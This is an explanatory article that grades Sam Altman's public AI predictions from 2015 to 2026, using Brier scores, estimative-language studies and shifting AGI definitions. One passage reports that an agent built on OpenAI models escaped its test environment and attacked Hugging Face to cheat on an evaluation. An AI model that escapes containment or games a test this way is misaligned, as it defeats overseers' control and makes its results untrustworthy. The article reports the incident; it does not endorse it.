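# Sam Altman's predictions about AI, 2015 to 2026, and how they turned out

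## How a public prediction can be scored

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since 2015 he has made public predictions about artificial intelligence, including when machines will match or surpass people, what they will discover, what they will cost and how they will affect jobs. These predictions matter because he also directs a company that builds the technology and raises the money to build it. These roles affect one another. In *Three Observations*, for instance, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future", and investors who believe this help to make it true. A reader commenting on Benjamin Todd's article *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that company heads have such strong motives to state short timelines that overhyping is part of their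 job. The suspicion is reasonable, but a motive to exaggerate does not show that any particular claim is exaggerated. Finding that out requires comparing the claim with what happened.

### The parts of a prediction

A prediction that outsiders can check has five parts: a date, a resolution test (the observation that would show it true or false), a hedge that signals how sure the speaker is, a definition of the main term, and someone to judge the outcome. Few public predictions have all five. In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the year "may" bring the first AI agents to "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. The prediction has a clear date and is hedged with "we believe" and "may". Its resolution test is weak because Altman didn't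 say how to measure a material change or how many companies it had to affect. The definition doesn't specify how much human direction is allowed, and Altman didn't name anyone to judge the outcome.

When a prediction has a weak resolution test, two people can agree on the facts and still dispute whether it came true. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months. The blogger jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded this "false in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. A commenter replied that lines were a fairly natural measure of an amount of code, and probably what Amodei had meant. They disagreed about what the prediction meant, so more evidence from software companies could not have settled the dispute.

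A prediction can have one of four statuses. It is resolved once events have shown it true or false, and open if its deadline hasn't passed. It is reframed if the speaker has since restated it with a different test or meaning, and unscorable if its wording was too vague for any event to settle it. Reframing can be honest, since people should revise their views when they learn more, but the original version still needs its own grade.

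Targets need to be treated separately from ordinary forecasts. A target is a result the speaker's own organisation is working to bring about, such as OpenAI's plan for an automated research intern, whereas an ordinary forecast concerns events outside the speaker's control. A chief executive can move staff and computers towards a goal, drop it when priorities change, or announce success by a test the company chose. Meeting a target is therefore evidence of execution at least as much as of foresight, and missing one may reflect a change of plan. Some targets also lack a deadline. In September 2025 Altman described a factory that would produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, and said only that reaching this would take years.

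### What a hedge is worth

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the usual way to score a forecast that includes a probability. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not), the score is (*p* − *o*)². A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose an executive says that a product will "likely" ship by June, and a reader takes "likely" to mean 70%. If the product ships, the score is 0.3², or 0.09. If it does not, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. Now suppose the executive says "may" instead, which one reader takes to mean 20% and another takes to mean 60%. If the product ships, the prediction scores 0.64 under the first reading, much worse than a coin toss, and 0.16 under the second, which is respectable. The score therefore depends on the number the reader assigns to the word.

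| Word | Read as | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| may | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| may | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| may | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The Brier score also penalises exaggeration, but only when a forecaster states a probability. If the real chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 40% and announces 90% adds 0.25 to the score they should expect.

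Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) how differently people can read the same phrase. In March 1951 his office warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds that meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

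Kent's remedy was a table in which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6. He put "likely" and "we believe" under "probable", but put "may", "might" and "could" under "possible", a word he wanted to reserve for events to which no one could assign odds. He thought vaguer phrases were popular because writers want one that seems to convey a definite meaning and yet "absolves us completely of the responsibility". According to a later introduction to Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

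In a companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark measured the disagreement by surveying 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Likely" passed easily, with 83% of analysts close to the most common answer of 70%. "May" passed narrowly, with 73% close to the most common answer of 50%. "Might" and "believe" failed, as did "next few years", which 19% of respondents took to mean two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. Policy officers, who read the estimates, consistently gave lower odds than the analysts who wrote them.

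These respondents were American officials in the 1960s, and a general audience reading a technology executive's blog could well differ more. Still, their answers help in interpreting Altman's words. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. On Wark's figures, "will likely" means about 70% and "may" about 50%, and the change of word seems deliberate. If "may" also means 50% in the January sentence about agents, that sentence scores 0.25 whether or not the prediction came true. Kent wanted "may" to carry no odds, in which case the sentence cannot be scored at all. Altman also wrote in *Reflections* that he and his colleagues were "pretty confident that in the next few years, everyone will see what we see". Wark's questionnaire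 of 41 expressions did not include "confident", and respondents could not agree on what "next few years" meant.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner retell Kent's story in their book *Superforecasting*, in a passage reprinted by Econlib (2017). Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018), conclude from it that forecasters should use numbers. Tetlock objects to vague forecasts because nobody can learn from them, since the forecaster can claim to have been right whatever happens.

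Even good probability estimates would not be enough to grade Altman precisely. A person who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten, so a single score is weak evidence, and an average is informative only over many separate questions. Altman has made fairly few predictions, and they tend to be right or wrong together because nearly all of them depend on how fast AI improves.

### What counts as AGI

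Many of the predictions concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and scoring them depends as much on how AGI is defined as on how the prediction is hedged. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is demanding because it excludes systems that need constant direction and systems that only equal people. It is also ambiguous, since "most" could refer to the number of tasks or to the wages paid for them. The charter does not exclude physical work, so a strict reader could require robots.

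In *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and loosely described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. This description drops the charter's requirement of autonomy and its mention of economic value, and replaces "outperform" with "human level" and "most" with "many". A system could meet it years before meeting the charter's definition. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses another wording, "generally smarter than humans". Altman has moved between several such definitions, so a date for AGI means little without the one he was using at the time.

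How AGI is defined has also had commercial consequences. Altman added a footnote to the February essay saying he did not intend to change the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, its largest partner. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) shows why he was careful. Under the company's structure at that time, OpenAI's board decided when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology that came before it. Altman sat on that board, so the body judging the outcome included the forecaster and had a financial stake in the decision.

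Goldman wrote about a five-level scale that OpenAI had shown its staff in July 2024. Level 1 is the conversational chatbot. Level 2 is a "reasoner", which solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools. Level 3 is the agent, Level 4 is AI that can aid in invention, and Level 5 is AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. Executives told staff that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. The scale helps somewhat in scoring predictions because it breaks one distant event into several nearer ones. But the thresholds are loose (a single useful suggestion to a chemist might count as aiding invention), and AGI does not appear on the scale. Goldman asked whether AGI arrives at Level 4, Level 5 or some level beyond, but had no way of knowing.

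OpenAI has since put less weight on the term AGI. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reported that the principles Altman published that April focus less on AGI than the charter did and more on present concerns. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it must be prepared to update its positions as it learns more. That is sensible for a company, but Altman's old predictions about AGI still depend on a term he now uses less.

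### Other forecasters as a yardstick

A forecast can be wrong and still be better than everyone else's, so Altman's record needs to be compared with those of other forecasters. The most useful comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which checks 18 months of forecasts against events. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

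Some forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%, and the solution gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible. Todd could call the estimate "woefully off" because it had a number and a date. The forecasters did better on the economy, since most had expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

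Some forecasts were accurate or too fast, which complicates the claim that almost everyone was too slow. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent to one survey expected AI to score 40% by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, and the result was 40.7%. Todd had forecast 32% by the end of 2026. The same survey was 20 points too low on Cybench, another benchmark. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario of rapid progress and found that its measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. jessicata also found that most of the predictions about 2025 in that collection had overestimated AI, but warned of a selection effect, since people who make notable short-term predictions tend to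 expect a lot.

It is also somewhat unclear which group makes the best benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in an earlier tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on short-run questions, and neither beat simple algorithms. Todd took several of the forecasts from the institute's current panel of experts and superforecasters. Both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

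Todd's finding about company leaders is still the natural starting point for Altman, with two cautions. It describes a group, so it can't be used to grade Altman's own predictions. And the allowance for lateness is a guide to what a reader should have believed at the time, but it doesn't affect whether the claim was true. If an event happens a year after the predicted deadline, the prediction was false, though much less wrong than if the event had never happened.

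Scorecards that name Altman offer little evidence about his accuracy. jessicata lists two of his claims under 2029 and 2030 but leaves them ungraded because those dates have not arrived. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that uses language models to check its verdicts, had settled five forecasts by August 2026 and counted four as missed. One of the four is Altman's sentence about agents, which the site lists as "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", omitting his "may".

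## Dates for AGI and superintelligence, 2015 to 2026

### Essays without a deadline

Altman was writing about when machines would surpass people before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), he described "superhuman machine intelligence", his term then for superintelligence, as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he gave no date for it. Because self-improving software might advance slowly for years and then very fast, he found it difficult to hold strong opinions on whether such machines were "ten or one hundred years away". The statement can't be scored as right or wrong because that range runs from 2025 to 2115, though it may have fairly reflected what anyone knew at the time.

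In a sequel he went slightly further and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away". He suggested that readers could start guessing a date by asking when a computer could simulate the brain's 100 trillion synapses, with neurons firing about five times a second. Multiplying those figures gives 500 trillion signals a second. The estimate covers only the hardware. Altman thought researchers working on the algorithms might be completely off track or a single discovery away.

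In the 2015 essay, Altman also complained that people have "a bad habit of changing the definition of machine intelligence" when a program succeeds and then claiming that the problem was never very hard. His examples were chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy* and self-driving cars. Raising the standard this way makes progress look slower than it is. Since 2024, critics have accused Altman of roughly the opposite, lowering the standard until existing systems pass.

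In *The Merge*, a post of December 2017, Altman wrote that "most guesses seem to be between 2025 and 2075". He was describing other people's guesses in Silicon Valley, which covered several different events, including people merging with machines and a genetically enhanced species overtaking ordinary humans, so 2025 should not be recorded as a date he missed. His own predictions in the post had no dates. He wrote that superhuman AI was going to happen unless humanity destroyed itself first, and that the merge would probably come sooner than most people thought. He added that people had perhaps stopped using the word "singularity" because it implies a single moment, whereas the merge looked gradual and had already begun with phones and social media.

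### From "conceivable" to "very surprised"

Altman first gave a deadline in May 2023, in a post with colleagues on governing superintelligence that called its arrival within ten years "conceivable". The prediction is open until May 2033, but almost nothing could prove it false, because a conceivable event may still not happen.

The best-known date comes from Altman's September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, where he wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days" (quoted in Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Counting from the essay, 2,000 days ends in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. By 6 December 2026 about 800 days had passed, so the prediction is open on any reading of "a few". The period sounds shorter in days than as five and a half to nearly fourteen years. The hedge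 is also weak, since Kent attached no odds to "possible".

That December, at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, Altman guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and "matter much less". He expected the world to go on in mostly the same way. He also said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI had raised would not arise when AGI arrived, and that a long period of further progress would separate AGI from superintelligence. Heath (2024), in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, contrasted this with OpenAI's statement nearly two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". The guess about timing can't be scored without knowing what most people expected. The guess about consequences is easier to fulfil under a looser definition of AGI, because a system that barely qualifies will matter less than one that outperforms people at most paid work.

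A month later, in *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Futurism asked what the traditional understanding was, since OpenAI had a formal definition but Altman had also called AGI "magic intelligence in the sky". TIME suggested that a general system might, for example, manage a complex coding project from start to finish or write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer. Such tasks could be used as tests for AGI, but Altman did not adopt any of them.

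Altman's sentence is a claim about what OpenAI knew in January 2025. The best evidence against it is his own statement, in the Forbes interview published about a year later, that AGI would still require "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". A company that needs many breakthroughs has a general method at most. Altman may have meant no more than that (in June 2025 he wrote that the least likely part of the work was over), but "know how to build" suggests much more. The claim is best classed as reframed.

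In January 2025, Altman's remarks were also taken to claim more than he meant. In an interview he mentioned ARC-AGI, a test designed to make models rely more on reasoning than on training data. A score of 85% counted as a pass, and OpenAI's new model had scored 87.5%. PYMNTS ran the headline *Sam Altman: OpenAI’s New Model Passes AGI Threshold*. But in the same interview Altman had said that some people would call each of OpenAI's five levels AGI, and that the levels were meant to replace the question of whether a system is AGI. On 20 January, amid rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he told his followers on X to cut their expectations "100x". "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," he wrote, as Fortune (2025) reported. His forecast about the next month had a clear deadline and proved correct.

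In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, but he didn't say how close. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users after a long build-up, and Altman called AGI "not a super useful term".

Altman made his firmest dated prediction in September 2025, when he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", according to Fortune (2025). If "very surprised" means a 5% chance of being wrong, the forecast scores 0.0025 if it comes true and about 0.90 if it does not. The test is easy to pass, because a pocket calculator does things that people cannot. A fairer reading requires intellectual work that human experts had been unable to do. The AI solution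 to the Navier–Stokes problem met that standard within a year, so on this reading the forecast came true more than three years early. Fortune, however, presented it as a prediction of when AI would surpass human intelligence, a much broader claim. In the *Die Welt* interview, Altman said he considered OpenAI's newest model smarter than himself, but conceded that AI might still fail at some things people find easy.

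### Claims that AGI has arrived

By late 2025 Altman was talking about AGI in the past tense. In remarks quoted by Windows Central, he proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. He described a fuzzy period in which a growing number of people think AGI exists, and said the mistake was that "we never defined that". But OpenAI's 2018 charter had defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The systems of 2025 did not meet that definition, so AGI had arrived only in some weaker sense.

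Forbes' profile *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future*, published in early February 2026, quoted a stronger claim from Altman: "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days after saying this, he told the magazine that he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a short item in The Verge, reports that he then mentioned the medium-sized breakthroughs and said he did not think a big one was necessary. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Forbes that he did not think they were "anywhere close" to AGI, and that reaching it was "not about Sam or me declaring it". Gizmodo took the exchange as a sign that people no longer accepted things merely because Altman said them. Altman disowned the literal reading of his claim within a few days, and the "spiritual" reading cannot be scored.

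Early in 2026 he also gave a date for something close to superintelligence. He suggested that data centres could hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. The prediction is still open, but it will probably be impossible to score because intellectual capacity has no agreed unit. Measuring it by calculations per second would give a different answer from measuring it by useful discoveries.

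In July he told the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Fortune (2026) reported the remark alongside a recent security failure, in which an agent powered by two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The incident was evidence of capability and poor containment, but it did not show that AI had begun the runaway improvement that "singularity" usually means.

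Altman's first specific deadline for AGI came in August. OpenAI's leaders gave TIME extensive interviews for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (Latent Space, 2026), an issue of an AI newsletter, summarised Altman's estimate as that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December. This is a paraphrase, and the exact words matter because a company can have a system that its chief executive would call AGI without declaring anything. Outsiders cannot examine a system that exists only inside the company, so there is no public test of the forecast, and Altman himself would judge whether it came true. The forecast was still open on 6 December.

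A week after the TIME article, OpenAI came close to declaring AGI. It released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Axios reported its announcement in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether the model could herald AGI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied, "I think it might be about this model", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The two statements leave it unclear whether Astra itself is AGI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler asked why, if AGI was here, his computer still couldn't arrange to get his mother home from the airport. He thought earlier models' role in supervising Astra's training was arguably far more important than the announcement.

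In November a video clip spread in which Altman seemed to say that OpenAI had achieved AGI. *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, explained that his full answer was different. An interviewer at a Semafor event asked whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI and so speeds up its own development. Altman answered that this, like AGI, had no clear line, and that one could not say there was no AGI before and suddenly there was. He said OpenAI was using its models to speed up work on the next ones but was "absolutely not" letting AI design its successors without human supervision. OpenAI had apparently made no formal declaration of AGI by 6 December.

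His language about the next stage stayed grand but became less definite. He said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). In July he had said that humanity was inside the singularity, but on a podcast released on 6 December he said it was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. It adds that the singularity has no agreed threshold and that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close.

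### How the dates, definitions and stakes moved

Six of these statements name or imply a period that can be compared with the calendar.

| Said in | What would arrive | Hedge | Implied date | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence | Hard to have strong opinions | 2025 to 2115 | Unscorable |
| May 2023 | Superintelligence | "Conceivable" | By May 2033 | Open |
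| September 2024 | Superintelligence | "Possible" | March 2030 to June 2038 | Open |
| September 2025 | Models that do what people cannot | "Very surprised" if not | By 2030 | True on a modest reading |
| Early 2026 | Most intellectual capacity in data centres | "Could" | End of 2028 | Open, with no agreed measure |
| August 2026 | AGI inside OpenAI | An estimate, known from a paraphrase | End of 2026 | Open |

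Altman's predicted dates have moved nearer, but unevenly. Three thousand days from September 2024 ends only five months before the ten-year period in the 2023 post, so the two predictions are nearly the same. "Decades away", written in 2015, means 2035 or later, which overlaps with the range in *The Intelligence Age*. The larger shift came between that essay and early 2026, when Altman began to speak of 2028. AI was improving faster than most forecasters had expected, and a good forecaster would have taken that into account, so moving the date earlier is not a fault in itself.

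The meaning of AGI became looser over the same years, so a nearer date for AGI partly reflects an easier target. Altman's idea of superintelligence became stricter. In the remarks quoted by Windows Central, he suggested that a system would qualify when it could do a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or scientist running a very large lab than any person, even one assisted by AI. This test gets harder as AI improves, because the assisted person improves too. A system might have to far surpass unaided people before it could beat people who use systems almost as good.

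In a post on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a more exact measure. They suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and track progress using perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described perplexity as a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a lower number is better. OpenAI called this its "closest approximation of model IQ". Outsiders could use perplexity to follow a trend, but it doesn't show where human ability lies on the scale, and Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be.

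Altman went from saying that AGI could elevate humanity to saying that most people might not notice its arrival, but his fears about superintelligence did not lessen. In 2015 he described the danger of superhuman machines, and in November 2026 he and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. A few days later he told the podcast's hosts that his confidence in starting full recursive self-improvement without harming people was "not super-high", as Sanders reported. He now expects most of the serious consequences to come after AGI, which fits what he said at DealBook. Anyone reassured in 2024 to hear that AGI would matter much less might have missed that he expected the larger risks to follow.

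### The charge of moving the goalposts

Critics have argued that Altman lowers the standard for AGI because it suits OpenAI. The company had a financial reason to lower it when he made the DealBook remark. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* (January 2025) reported that exclusivity agreements made in 2023 tied OpenAI to Microsoft until OpenAI officially declared that it had achieved AGI. An easier definition could have ended that exclusivity sooner. The Verge had also heard that OpenAI planned to combine its models and present the result as AGI. However, Microsoft reportedly used its own test, a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits, and OpenAI was then losing money even on its $200-a-month subscriptions. The profit test sets a specific number, but it measures commercial success, so a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away would fail it.

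Altman replies that AGI arrives gradually, not at a single moment. In 2015 he allowed that the change might be so gradual that people would barely perceive it, and he made the point at length in *The Merge*. OpenAI had no comparable deadline to meet then, so he did not invent the argument to escape a failed prediction. In *The Gentle Singularity* he compared progress to a smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. The argument also explains why informed people such as Altman and Nadella could disagree so widely about the same technology.

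A gradual process can still have milestones. The law sets an age at which childhood ends, even though children grow up gradually. OpenAI sometimes sets milestones too. *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026) reports Altman's announcement in September 2026 that the company had reached its goal of an AI research intern. Altman could also choose a demanding test for AGI and keep to it, while admitting that the exact line was arbitrary.

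His statements of August and November 2026 are also hard to reconcile. If AGI has no clear line, OpenAI cannot cross one by the end of December, and Altman can only decide to call a system AGI by then. If he does, the August forecast will be true in his sense of AGI, but the system may or may not meet the charter's definition.

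## Agents, discoveries and automated research

Four of Altman's predictions are about specific kinds of work and have deadlines by the end of 2026, so outsiders can check them more easily than his dates for AGI. They cover agents in companies, competitive programming, new discoveries and OpenAI's own research. Two more, about robots and a fully automated AI researcher, have later deadlines.

### Agents in the workforce

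In January 2025, Altman predicted that agents might change what companies produce that year. In June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". This claim about what agents can do does not confirm his prediction about company output, because an agent may be capable of useful work long before firms buy it, learn to trust it and reorganise around it.

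The June claim was fair, at least for programming. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had recently proposed measuring agents by their time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when a model completes it half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) timed skilled people and tested AI models on the same tasks, and found that the best models of March 2025 had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. Tasks that take a programmer 50 minutes require real cognitive work, but an agent that failed half of them would need close supervision.

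The evidence on companies is much less favourable to Altman. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests whether agents can complete freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The index covers many kinds of work besides programming, so it may understate what agents were doing for software firms. But even at OpenAI, the median researcher, ranked by agent usage, was using coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September. If agents had not yet transformed the work of the people who build them, they are unlikely to have transformed most other companies. Todd's review also found no large effect on economic output as late as October 2026.

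If the prediction requires a visible change in companies' output, it did not come true in 2025. But the prediction set no threshold, so a defender could still point to a few software teams and call it true.

Agents have improved a great deal since. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, more than 16 times the best score of 13 months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a stricter test that month, which tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee.

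Altman's description of agents in *Three Observations* fits the agents of 2026 well and has held up better than the date he gave elsewhere. He described a software agent that would eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience could do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision, would not have the biggest new ideas and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He didn't say when such an agent would arrive, so this prediction can't be called late.

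### The best competitive programmer

In early 2025 Altman said that an unreleased OpenAI model ranked among the world's top 50 competitive programmers and would probably be first by the end of the year, according to 21CTO's *OpenAI's Secret Internal Model Rivals Top Programmers* and a forum post titled *OpenAI CEO claims company's private AI system ranks among top 50*. The forum poster wondered how anyone measures such a ranking. Whether the prediction came true depends on the measure used, because competitive programming has no single world championship.

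| Contest | OpenAI's result | First place? |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, heuristic division, July 2025 | Second to one human | No |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2025 | 98th percentile | No |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | 12 of 12 problems; best human team solved 11 | Yes |
| Codeforces ranking, September 2025 | Behind at least a few dozen people | No |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, algorithm division, 2026 | 5 of 5 problems, ahead of every human | Yes, after the deadline |

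The best evidence for Altman comes from the ICPC, a contest for university teams. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system received the problems in the same form as the students and that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the event. The system's first answer was correct on 11 problems. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that GPT-5 solved those 11 and that an experimental model solved the hardest one on its ninth attempt. Altman's claim was about a single model and the whole world, but the winner here was a combination of models competing against students.

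His claim that the model was in the top 50 fits a continuous ranking of individuals, such as the one on the website Codeforces, better than an annual final. By that measure, the prediction was still unfulfilled in September 2025, when the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge noted that a few dozen people remained ahead of the best models. OpenAI's model also lost narrowly to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, in the heuristic division of AtCoder, a Japanese contest, according to wes-roth's *OpenAI's Internal Model Almost Wins World Coding Competition*. That division gives 12 finalists ten hours to find the best solution they can to an open-ended problem. At the Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, OpenAI's system reached gold-medal level, but The Decoder put it at the 98th percentile.

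The prediction therefore came true for one major contest in 2025 but apparently not for the ranking Altman had in mind, though he was close. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, from The Decoder, reported that the organisers of the 2026 AtCoder finals offered 600,000 yen to anyone who could both beat the AI and finish first, and nobody did. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* cautioned that human programmers were not obsolete yet. Much of a programmer's job lacks the precise problem statements and ways to check answers that contests provide.

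### Novel insights and robots

After the ICPC, Rohaninejad said the real milestone would be systems that discover new knowledge. Altman had already called this "likely" for 2026 in *The Gentle Singularity*, but he wrote of "novel insights", and even a small discovery would count as one. Google DeepMind had announced such a discovery a month before the essay, when it said its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. A stricter test would be a result that experts had wanted for years and that needed a new idea.

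The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, passes that test. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. Every rule links two variables so that choosing a value for one leaves exactly one allowed value for the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some choice of values satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles in which no choice satisfies more than a few. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

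This matters because the difficulty carries over to many practical problems. In Max-Cut, for example, the aim is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Such a construction is close to what "novel insight" means. OpenAI also published a formal version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

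The Navier–Stokes solution is a less clear example of machine insight because the credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work, Live Science reported in September 2026.

OpenAI's other mathematics from October contained some errors. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others the same day. These errors matter to anyone checking AI's output, but Altman did not predict that every insight would be correct. His forecast came true almost three months before its deadline, and it scores 0.09 if "likely" is read as 70%.

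Altman wrote only that robots that do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027. He presumably meant a machine that can do many different jobs, because he goes on in the essay to imagine a million humanoid robots that drive trucks, run factories and build more robots. Taken literally, the prediction was already true when he wrote it, since robots had welded cars for decades and driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers. Today's working robots are mostly built for specific work in a factory, a warehouse or a mapped city. The prediction is open until the end of 2027, and if a general-purpose robot appears, people will probably argue about how many tasks it has to do and how often it may ask for help.

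### The automated research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. The Information attributed both dates, which are targets rather than ordinary forecasts, to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

OpenAI said in its post of 6 September that it had met the 2026 target. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At least the length of the tasks was set before the company knew what its agents would be able to do. In March 2026, six months before the deadline, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) quoted Pachocki as saying that the intern would be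 able to take on delegated tasks "that would take a person a few days".

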